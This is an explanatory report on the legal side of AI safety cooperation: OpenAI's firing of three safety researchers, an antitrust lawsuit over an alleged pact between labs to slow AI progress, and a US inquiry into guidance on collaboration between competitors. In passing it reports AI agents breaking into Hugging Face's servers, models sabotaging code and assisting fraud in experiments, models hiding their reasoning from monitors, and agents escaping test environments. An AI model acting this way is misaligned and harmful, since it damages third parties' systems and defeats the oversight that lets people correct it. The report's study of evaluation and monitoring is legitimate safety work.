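Labs can do some of this work without a joint project. Anthropic described a study, led by participants in its fellowship programme, that put more than 300,000 difficult choices to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud in experiments. One of the researchers worked at Anthropic and another at the UK AI Security Institute. Publishing testing tools also helps, because a lab can then run a rival's tests on its own unreleased model without showing that model to anyone. Anthropic has published Petri, an open-source tool in which AI agents create test situations for other models.

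## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information. They deny wrongdoing and say the company punished them for speaking up about safety or for working with outside researchers. Part of the dispute concerns METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a failure. US law gives little protection to employees who share safety information outside the company, unless they share it with a public official or a lawyer.

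### The investigation

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in the summer, OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records of the attack, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak was the groups' technical contact at OpenAI. Balesni also worked on OpenAI's investigation, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

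On 1 September The Information published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly improved performance while making its reasoning less visible to people. Safety researchers care about this because reading a model's reasoning is one of the main ways to catch it planning something harmful.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. Its security team called in the three researchers and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their Signal chats. The company suspected them of giving details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. It reportedly found that they had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with him (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity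 incidents’*).

### The two accounts

On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety bodies. They denied being The Information's source or engaging in any misconduct in their dealings with METR. They said they had never given OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that the reason for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it.

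OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations, including continuing to work with outside researchers and preserving people's ability to monitor models. METR declined to comment.

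OpenAI has not publicly identified a message or document that broke its rules, so outsiders cannot judge the main accusation. The disappearing messages do not settle it, because people use them for ordinary privacy, and the deleted texts could have contained either a leak or evidence that would have cleared the researchers. Wang's case may differ from the other two, since the reason she reports has nothing to do with evaluators.

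Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can sincerely care about safety and still send something the rules forbid, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome.

Balesni's work came closest to sharing between labs. According to the letter, he was doing "cross-company work" on OpenAI's commitments to keep its models monitorable, and he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. If OpenAI had approved that work, any dispute would be over whether he removed enough detail. Engineers and lawyers could easily disagree about that, because a description of why a model is hard to monitor may reveal how the company built it.

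### Pressure from Congress, and an earlier dismissal

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asked him to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. The letter, which was not a subpoena, requested answers to 11 sets of questions by 13 November. These included what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns.

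OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher, over an alleged leak. According to Free Press Journal, he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Two months later, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

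### Four rules on disclosure

A company can sue and fire an employee who reveals its secrets. Some rules protect her only from the lawsuit, and others only from dismissal. Protection from dismissal matters more in California than it might elsewhere, because employers there can generally dismiss staff without giving a reason, unless a contract or a specific law prevents it.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives an individual immunity from liability under federal and state trade-secret law if she discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She may also disclose it in a court filing made under seal. The immunity does not stop her employer from dismissing her, and it may not end a trade-secret suit quickly. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurer's employee had taken company documents and given them to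 his lawyer. A federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the insurer's claim at the outset because he had not yet established that he took them only to report wrongdoing.

California's SB 53, which also requires frontier developers to publish safety information, prohibits retaliation against employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single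 incident.

If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, SB 53 requires the developer to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a fairly high standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. The three researchers' best argument under the act would probably rest on concerns they raised inside OpenAI, since the act does not list METR as a protected recipient. They would have to show that those concerns were about a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act, and Wang might also have to show that a programme manager's duties fall within the act's definition of a covered employee. OpenAI would point to its investigation in its defence.

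In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that has not become law. It would protect people who report violations of federal law involving AI, security lapses that could let someone steal the technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. They could report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or their own managers. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay. Federal law already protects employees who report criminal price-fixing to the government, so a researcher who reported that two labs had fixed prices would be better protected than one who reported an unsafe but lawful model.

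The EU Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 is the broadest of the four. Courts must reject a trade-secret claim if the person revealed misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. They must also reject it if the person was exercising freedom of expression or protecting a legitimate interest recognised by EU or national law. The directive does not limit who may receive the information, but it covers only trade-secret claims, so it does not protect anyone's job.

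### One finding and four recipients

Suppose an engineer at Lab A discovers that its monitoring system misses one in five attempts by a model to hide what it is doing. Lab A had promised in its published safety framework to fix such failures before release, but it released the model anyway. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so she has a violation to report. She could tell a regulator, an evaluator that Lab A has hired, a friend at Lab B, or a journalist.

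| Rule | Regulator | Hired evaluator | Friend at Lab B | Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defend Trade Secrets Act (lawsuits) | Protected, if in confidence and solely to report the violation | Generally not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| SB 53 (retaliation) | Protected, if state attorney general or federal authority | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| Proposed federal law (retaliation) | Protected | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
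| EU Trade Secrets Directive (lawsuits) | Probably protected | Possibly protected | Possibly protected, but hard to argue | Possibly protected |

Reporting to a regulator is the safest choice, but SB 53 would not protect a report to some regulators, such as the EU's AI Office. The federal immunity requires a suspected violation, so the engineer would also lose it if Lab A had made no promise about monitoring and broken no other law. She could still rely on SB 53 if the danger was serious enough.

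The most surprising gap in protection concerns disclosures to the evaluator. If Lab A has authorised her to tell the evaluator about the monitoring system, she has not misappropriated anything and needs no immunity. But if she discloses more than Lab A approved, perhaps when answering a follow-up question in a private chat, neither American statute clearly protects her. The federal immunity covers confidential disclosures made "indirectly" to an official, so she might have an argument if the evaluator was meant to pass her report on. She would probably be protected if the evaluator were a federal body, because SB 53 protects reports to a federal authority.

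Her friend at Lab B could make the best use of the finding, since Lab B may have the same fault in its own system, but none of the American rules covers this conversation. Legislators wrote them to expose wrongdoing to someone who can punish or correct it, and Lab B has no such power over Lab A. Even in Europe, she would have to explain why telling a competitor served the public interest. Her case under the wrongdoing exception would be weaker still if she shared only the technical lesson and left out Lab A's broken promise, because a monitoring failure is not misconduct.

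A journalist could warn every lab at once, but would also inform attackers. The EU's whistleblower directive comes close to what the 2024 open letter requested. It protects people from retaliation for going public if they first reported a breach to the authorities and got no appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. The AI Act extends the directive to breaches of its own rules.

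### Control and fear

OpenAI said that its work depended on "a high degree of trust", Chan reported. Its case is stronger than that remark suggests. OpenAI chose to let METR and Redwood see its records. If employees tell evaluators more in private chats than the agreed access allows, the company no longer knows what an evaluator has learned, and a method could reach a rival through people who work with several labs. Its lawyers would then have good reason to narrow the next evaluator's access. A company that ignores leaks may also find it harder to convince a court that it took reasonable steps to keep its secrets.

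The researchers reply that their dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They also fear that OpenAI will use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving evaluators much less access. OpenAI says it remains committed to outside evaluators, and Altman had promised on 12 September to expand their access. The access METR gets for its next investigation will be better evidence of OpenAI's commitment than either side's statements.

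Internal reporting does not always make up for less contact with outsiders. In their letter, the House Democrats cite The New York Times as reporting that two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast to release the models on time. An evaluator who had heard the same warning might have pressed harder and could perhaps have told other labs to check their own monitoring.

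Nobody has measured how much the dismissals have discouraged OpenAI's staff from speaking. SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and brief officers and directors on it every quarter, so OpenAI's directors could get a rough idea from the number of reports. A sharp fall after October would support the researchers, though it could also mean there were fewer problems to report.

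Much of the fear probably comes from not knowing what the rules forbid. Researchers can follow a strict rule if it is clear, but Korbak's colleagues have heard only that he communicated with METR in the wrong way. OpenAI may have legal reasons not to discuss individuals in public, but it could still tell its staff which kinds of message break the rules. It could also accept Balesni's invitation to raise any specific concerns directly with the three researchers.

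A lab could settle most of this in its contract with the evaluator. It could name the subjects staff may discuss and the channel they must use, and promise not to discipline anyone who answers in good faith within those limits. It could also let the evaluator share technical lessons with other labs after the lab has had a few days to remove its secrets. Evaluators are in a good position to insist on such terms, since a lab that wants credit for an independent investigation needs their agreement.

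## The lawsuit over an alleged agreement to slow AI development

In September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow the improvement of their models (*Buist v. Anthropic*). The plaintiffs cite the labs' joint talks about safety as evidence of the alleged agreement, so the case also matters to labs that only want to exchange safety findings.

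### From a petition to a lawsuit

Some labs had been calling for a slower pace for months. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes a June essay in which Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international framework for slowing AI development. The signatories said "intense competitive pressure" kept any lab from slowing down alone. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the petition's wording.

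On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive published his own proposal. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that labs must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He was worried that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and that a more capable group of agents behaving like those that broke into Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

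1. Each lab gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for anyone else.
2. Labs in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. He also wrote that some forms of coordination in the second step would be "legally challenging" and require government support. The government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

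Dario Amodei's rivals replied to his essay the same day, according to the plaintiffs' account in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026). Within about an hour, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and committed OpenAI to the first step. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the essay the right path forward and linked it to an industry standards body he had proposed in July.

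Two days later Altman said that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be". He also said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation "to begin the work of providing this confidence". That remark is vaguer than a promise to slow down, since a lab can also provide confidence by giving evaluators access or publishing test results. On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun some weeks earlier. The subscribers sued three days after his statement.

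### What the subscribers allege

The plaintiffs, whom Law360 describes as AI users in Florida and California, want to represent paying subscribers nationwide to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini. Their only claim is under section 1 of the Sherman Act.

Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that every factual source in the complaint is either a named executive's public statement or a press report. The plaintiffs cite no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptances. In their words, the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They also allege that company representatives had met regularly in a working group since July.

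The plaintiffs use the order of events to argue that the labs knew the legal risk. Amodei said that certain talks would need a waiver, no government body had granted one, and Altman said that OpenAI would not wait. The plaintiffs say the waiver request shows that the companies understood their conduct as coordination, and that going ahead without one shows intent. *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a post Hetzscholdt credits to ChatGPT-5.6, adds that WIRED had reported OpenAI asking members of Congress whether an industry-wide slowdown could violate antitrust law.

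The argument that a company admitted wrongdoing by asking whether the plan was legal is one of the weaker parts of the case. A company that asks may simply be careful, and a court that treated the question as an admission would discourage others from asking. The plaintiffs can also win without this argument, because a civil claim under section 1 of the Sherman Act does not require proof that the defendants meant to break the law.

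The alleged harm is unusual because subscription prices did not rise. The plaintiffs argue that subscribers pay for ongoing improvements as well as for today's model. If the labs agree to improve their models more slowly, subscribers get less for the same price, which the plaintiffs call a "quality-adjusted overcharge". They want treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

By 3 October the plaintiffs had served all four companies, but none had responded in court, according to Levine. OpenAI's response was due on 14 October and the others' a day later. Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins is due to hold the first case conference on 23 December. The companies did not immediately answer reporters' requests for comment when the subscribers sued. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reported that a California federal judge had dismissed an antitrust claim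 other ChatGPT users brought against Microsoft, but that claim was about OpenAI's use of Microsoft's cloud computing rather than a slowdown.

### Agreement or agreement in opinion

Rivals often behave alike without agreeing to. If one petrol station cuts its price, the one across the road may do the same. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that parallel conduct alone is not enough to start an antitrust case, and that plaintiffs must allege facts that make an agreement plausible. The plaintiffs accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The Court found their allegations insufficient, even though they cited a chief executive's public remark that competing there might earn a quick dollar but would not be right.

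The *Buist* plaintiffs can cite many statements but hardly any conduct, because they sued six days after Amodei's essay. The lack of conduct need not defeat them on the question of agreement, because section 1 forbids the agreement itself, even before anyone carries it out.

The plaintiffs' best precedent is probably *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). A cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, proposing minimum ticket prices and other restrictions, and each distributor could see that the other seven had received it. The Supreme Court held that the distributors had conspired because they knew joint action was being proposed and went along with it. A public essay addressed to an entire industry is even easier to see. But the distributors had imposed the terms in the letter, whereas it is much less clear what the labs accepted.

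The evidence also differs from one defendant to the next:

| Defendant | Evidence of agreement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei proposed limits on the rate of progress, and the company was already working with two rivals | He said that some of this coordination would need government support |
| OpenAI | Altman endorsed pacing and said progress should be slower; Lehane confirmed the joint work | The step Altman committed to was admitting evaluators |
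| Google | Hassabis endorsed the essay, and Google DeepMind took part in the joint work | He connected the essay with a standards body |
| SpaceXAI | Musk wrote that Amodei was right | Lehane did not name the company as part of the joint work |

None of the quoted statements specifies the size or length of a slowdown. An illegal agreement can be informal, but a court still has to find that the companies committed to a common plan. Four executives who share an opinion about their industry have not necessarily made such a commitment.

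The joint work that Lehane confirmed may have included the missing commitment, or it may have covered only test formats and incident reports. The plaintiffs can find out only if the judge lets the case proceed to discovery, when they could demand the working group's messages and minutes. In a 2016 case about air fares, a federal judge let passengers proceed with a claim that four American airlines had agreed to limit the number of seats they offered. The passengers relied partly on executives' public remarks about "capacity discipline", but they also pointed to the airlines' limited growth. The *Buist* plaintiffs probably have a fair chance of reaching discovery against the three labs that worked together, and a poor one against SpaceXAI unless they find more evidence.

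### Is slower progress an output restriction?

If there was an agreement, the next dispute would be over which legal test applies. The plaintiffs say that competitors who agree to hold back improvements restrict both output and quality. On that view, the court should condemn the agreement under the per se rule, without considering the labs' reasons for it.

The labs could reply that they still sell as much access to their models as customers want, and that those models are still improving. A promise to improve more slowly is more like postponing next year's product than closing half a factory. American courts have had few chances to rule on such agreements. The 1969 case against the carmakers, for example, ended in a settlement. Because judges tend to avoid the per se rule when an arrangement is unfamiliar, the labs would have a reasonable argument for the rule of reason.

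The defendants' argument would be even stronger if the delay were part of a useful joint project. Antitrust lawyers call a restriction "ancillary" if competitors reasonably need it to make a legitimate venture work, and courts judge ancillary restrictions under the rule of reason. For example, labs running a joint testing programme might need a rule against releasing a model while it is being tested. A general limit on the rate of progress serves no separate project, so the plaintiffs could call it a "naked" restriction, which courts treat much more harshly.

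### When engineers argued that competition was dangerous

The rule of reason would let the labs offer justifications for the agreement, but the court might not accept safety as one. The main precedent is the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*.

The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics stopped members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. When the Justice Department sued, the society argued that engineers who had to compete on price would cut corners and endanger people who used their buildings and bridges. The Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the danger was real. It called the defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", and said that exceptions for potentially dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

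The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so a judge applying the rule of reason may not ask whether the public would be better off with less of it. It reasoned similarly in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), when it refused to accept the NCAA's wider social aims as an excuse for limiting benefits for college athletes. A judge could therefore believe everything Amodei says about the danger and still reject it as a defence.

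Felstead thinks courts are unlikely to accept that competition is too dangerous for a particular industry, but sees some merit in the argument that AI is different. The possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from a lab, so a court might be more lenient towards a pause triggered by failed tests and monitored by outsiders. But a badly built bridge also endangers mostly people who did not hire the engineer, and the Court knew that when it ruled in 1978. AI differs mainly in how many people a failure could hurt, which is a strong reason for Congress to act but a weaker one for a judge to depart from the precedent.

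A second difference is that the labs' restriction deals with the danger more directly. The engineers' rule suppressed price competition in the hope that better work would follow, whereas a lab would stop working on a model because the model had just helped a tester design a pathogen. This would help the labs show that the restriction was necessary, but they would first have to persuade the court that safety counts as a benefit to competition.

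The labs' most promising argument is therefore that agreeing on a credible test would help customers. A business can hardly tell how likely an AI agent is to attack someone else's servers, so it may buy nothing, or buy from a lab that tests badly. With a shared test, customers could compare models and would buy with more confidence. There is some precedent for presenting a social aim as a benefit to customers. In *United States v. Brown University* (1993), an appeals court ordered a fuller analysis of an agreement between elite universities on financial aid, partly because the agreement might have given poorer students more choice.

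This argument is much stronger for common tests than for a slowdown. Once customers can compare models, they can choose the safer one, and the labs have less need to agree on how fast to develop AI.

The *Buist* plaintiffs do not dispute that AI is dangerous. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that it "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing its own progress for safety, but say antitrust law forbids companies to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 1978.

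### Proving that subscribers lost something

Proving injury is probably the plaintiffs' biggest problem. The Clayton Act lets private parties sue for damages over an antitrust violation only if it injured their business or property. The plaintiffs concede that the alleged agreement was too recent to have affected the products on sale, but argue that it had already changed the companies' plans for investment and releases.

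The plaintiffs would have to prove that the agreement delayed a better model and show what the delay cost them. In a hypothetical case, a subscriber pays a lab $20 a month, and the agreement delays the lab's better model from January to April. If that model was worth an extra $5 a month to her, she lost $15, which the court would triple to $45. For ten million such subscribers, damages would total $450 million.

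The arithmetic is easy, but the January date would be hard to prove. The plaintiffs would need to show when the model would have appeared without the agreement, and that the agreement caused the delay. Labs also delay models because of technical problems, shortages of computing power or their own safety concerns. For instance, OpenAI paused some of its training after the breach of Hugging Face, well before Amodei published his essay. Frequent releases since September would help the defendants, though the plaintiffs could reply that there would have been more without the agreement.

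The labs could also argue that a safer model is worth more to the subscriber and that the court should subtract that added value from her loss.

An injunction is easier to justify than damages, because the Clayton Act allows one against threatened harm, but a court might struggle to word it. A judge could forbid the companies to carry out or discuss a joint limit on progress, but would not order them to train models faster, and each company could still decide independently to develop slowly. The wording would matter more to safety work than damages would, because a ban on discussing "the pace of development" might make lawyers nervous about any conversation in which one lab tells another that a model is not ready.

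### Asking the government for a slowdown

Companies may jointly ask the government for a law that would reduce competition, even if that is their aim. The Supreme Court established this in *Noerr* (1961), in which railways had campaigned for laws that would hurt truckers. The July petition should fall well within this protection, since it asked the US government to act. According to Fortune, the plaintiffs accept that the companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

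Amodei's essay is more ambiguous. The labs can fairly describe its second step as a request for permission, because he said that it would require government support, but the plaintiffs can also fairly describe it as a proposal to competitors. The protection for petitioning would not cover a private agreement the companies reached while waiting for an answer.

Companies also may not restrict competition to pressure the government. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, DC, who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. The lawyers were free to lobby for higher pay, but their joint refusal was an illegal boycott. AI labs that jointly paused development until Congress passed a safety law would face the same objection, even if they meant to serve the public.

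Informal encouragement from officials gives little protection. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their programme to support petrol prices. The Court held that official knowledge or tacit approval gave them no immunity. Even if a politician praises pacing, a lab would still need an actual exemption, and the companies' requests for one have met strong political resistance.

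### Four ways to coordinate a pause

The executives' statements in September were vague, but researchers have described in some detail how a coordinated pause might work. In Alaga and Schuett's scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and notifies the other developers, who stop work on similar models. They resume once they have reduced the danger and the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

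The table sets out Felstead's assessment of the antitrust risk, according to what makes the other labs stop:

| Arrangement | Why Lab B stops when Lab A's model fails | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low |
| Shared auditor | Lab B's own contract with the auditor | Intermediate |
| Pausing agreement | Lab B's promise to Lab A | High, possibly illegal per se |
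| Statute | The law requires it | Largely removed |

The legally safest private arrangement is also the least likely to work. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, asked all labs to pause training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused. A lab that stops alone can expect to lose customers to one that carries on. Commitments, notification, checks on compliance and penalties for cheating would make a pause more likely to hold. But as Felstead points out, they would also help a plaintiff prove that the labs had an agreement and what its terms were.

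Even with a shared auditor, a court could infer an agreement among all the labs if each signed its contract knowing that its rivals had signed the same one, much as in the case of the film distributors. The design also restrains labs that have done nothing wrong, since Lab B must stop work when Lab A's model fails, perhaps before anyone has tested Lab B's.

A narrower version would avoid much of this. The auditor could require only the failing lab to stop, and could send the others a technical warning. Each could then check its own model and decide what to do. Some might continue anyway, but they would know about the danger, and the labs would have a far better defence than if they had all promised to stop.

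A pause that covers one type of model and ends when the developer has fixed a specific danger is also easier to defend than an open-ended promise by every lab to slow down. It is harder for a plaintiff to argue that a less restrictive agreement would have worked.

Two months after the lawsuit began, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. Amodei described the steps Anthropic was already taking as "voluntary and unilateral". Unilateral steps and legal requirements carry the least antitrust risk.

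### What it means for labs that only share findings

The plaintiffs object to collective restraint, so a victory for them would not make it illegal to tell a rival about a jailbreak. But useful safety information often slows a company's development. If Lab A reports that a training method led its model to hide its reasoning, Lab B may find the same fault in its own model and postpone the release by six weeks. Lab B's subscribers would then wait longer, but Lab B would have made the decision alone and for a good reason.

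The legal position changes if Lab B asks whether Lab A will hold back too, and waits for the answer. The labs are then discussing when to release their products, and a plaintiff could present Lab A's reply as an acceptance. Lab B should not ask, but this advice is hard to follow because Lab B will worry most about Lab A's plans when it is considering a costly delay.

Public statements need similar care. A lab can safely announce that it is delaying its own model, or that it would support a law requiring all labs to delay theirs. A promise to slow down if competitors do the same, like the one in Anthropic's June essay, is riskier because a competitor can accept it.

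In a 2015 case about guitar prices, the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind the court hearing *Buist*, held that taking part in trade association meetings did not by itself suggest an illegal agreement. The risk rises when the same group discusses both vulnerabilities and the pace of development, because the plaintiffs' lawyers can then ask for all its records. Labs would do better to discuss the two subjects in separate groups, each with a written agenda. They should also keep written records, since a record of why each lab delayed its model may be the best evidence that it decided alone.

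The case could easily end without a ruling on whether the labs made an illegal agreement. If the judge dismissed it because the subscribers had not yet lost anything, other subscribers could still sue once they could point to a delayed model.

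## The 2026 US inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors

In February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC asked the public what new guidance on cooperation between competitors should contain. The agencies had withdrawn their main guidance over the previous three years, leaving a lab that planned to share safety findings with little to rely on from them except the 2014 statement on cyber threats. Several submissions asked for a safe harbour for AI safety. The agencies could offer one without Congress, but it would limit only their own enforcement.

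### The guidance that firms lost

Firms exchanging information relied mainly on policy statements that the agencies had written for the health-care industry in the 1990s. Statement 6 contained the safety zone for exchanges run by a third party, which required that the data be at least three months old, that at least five firms contribute to each statistic, and that no firm account for more than 25 per cent of it. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission*, a submission by a technology-policy think tank, notes a further condition that the results must not let any participant work out another's figures.

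Lawyers used the safety zone far outside health care. One respondent to *The Prompt* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's July survey of antitrust experts, said that many had relied on Statement 6 for nearly three decades "across a broad swath of industries". The Justice Department withdrew the statements in February 2023, and the FTC followed that July.

AI labs would have had trouble meeting the zone's conditions. Suppose five labs report how often their AI agents escaped from a test environment, and the figures are 12, 8, 8, 6 and 6. The first lab accounts for 30 per cent of the 40 escapes, so the total fails the 25 per cent condition. A warning about a new jailbreak would fail almost every condition, and would be of little use after three months. Exchanges outside the zone were not illegal, but firms had to assess them case by case, as they now must for all exchanges.

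The 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors covered joint projects more generally. Their safety zone for firms with up to 20 per cent of a market excluded agreements that were illegal per se, so it would not have protected a pact to slow development, even between small labs. Large companies probably found the guidelines more useful for explaining how the agencies would analyse a project outside the zones.

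According to ITIF's summary, the agencies said they withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 because the guidelines had fallen behind the case law, relied partly on policy statements that had already been withdrawn, used outdated methods of analysis, and did not address newer technologies such as AI and algorithmic pricing. These were reasonable grounds for a revision, but the agencies offered no replacement. Melissa Holyoak, an FTC commissioner who dissented, warned that businesses would be left "grasping in the dark".

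### What the agencies asked

The Justice Department announced the inquiry, which it is conducting with the Federal Trade Commission, on 23 February 2026. The agencies asked which topics, new technologies and business models needed more guidance, and which legal, economic or technological developments they should consider. Their examples included algorithmic pricing and data sharing, but the announcement did not mention AI safety. They later extended the comment deadline from 24 April to 21 May, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026).

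Both agencies' leaders seemed keen to replace the guidelines. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the antitrust division, said replacing them was "key to promoting certainty". Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, said the previous administration had withdrawn the old version "entirely out of spite and resentment". But the agencies do not appear to have published a draft by early December 2026.

New guidelines might not restore the old safety zone, which depended on how old and how aggregated the data was. The Justice Department's position in the frozen-potato case is hard to reconcile with such a zone. Law360 reported that Ferguson had doubts about the AI companies' request for an exemption, so the agencies could easily produce guidelines that help labs exchange technical findings but don't help them coordinate a slowdown.

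### What the submissions say about AI safety

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, devoted its submission to AI and asked for a safe harbour covering both AI security (whether someone can compromise a system) and AI safety (whether the system behaves as intended). It argued that industry-led work would reduce the need for heavy regulation. It also wanted the agencies to update their 2014 statement, which focuses on technical data such as threat signatures and IP addresses and does not adequately cover jailbreaks or poisoned training data.

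The institute would extend the safe harbour to hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. That could be difficult because labs compete on how rarely their models hallucinate. If two labs discussed how much each expected to reduce hallucinations in its next model, they would be discussing the quality of future products. The safe harbour would therefore have to protect explanations of how a lab reduced hallucinations, but not forecasts of how much it will reduce them.

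Alden Abbott, a former FTC general counsel, wrote a submission for the Mercatus Center, a generally pro-market research centre. He asked for safe harbours or presumptions of legality for several kinds of cooperation, including standards and safety testing. In a passage the Competitive Enterprise Institute quotes, he would exclude naked agreements on price or output, restraints unrelated to the joint project, and exchanges of sensitive information that the project does not need. His proposal would therefore help labs test one another's models but would not protect an agreement to build less capable ones.

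According to Just Security, RAND, a research organisation that often advises the US government, also urged the agencies to issue guidance on AI security risks, as did the Council on Strategic Risks and the Law Reform Institute. The institute's support is unsurprising, since the article's authors developed a legislative proposal through it.

Anthropic does not appear to have made a submission. The Competitive Enterprise Institute quotes a request from June 2023, when Anthropic told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency, that regulators should issue guidance on "permissible AI industry safety coordination". The leading labs have complained about legal uncertainty for years, so it is odd that they left so much of the argument to think tanks. They may have preferred to make their case privately or to ask Congress for something stronger.

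The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) used AI labs as its main example of how legal uncertainty prevents cooperation. It asked the agencies to restore the safety zone for collaborations with up to 20 per cent of the market and to add a 25 per cent zone for joint research, like the EU's, with two years' grace for ventures that grow past the limit. The leading labs would probably exceed either limit, so they would benefit more from ICLE's proposal to let firms share technical information about cyber threats regardless of market share.

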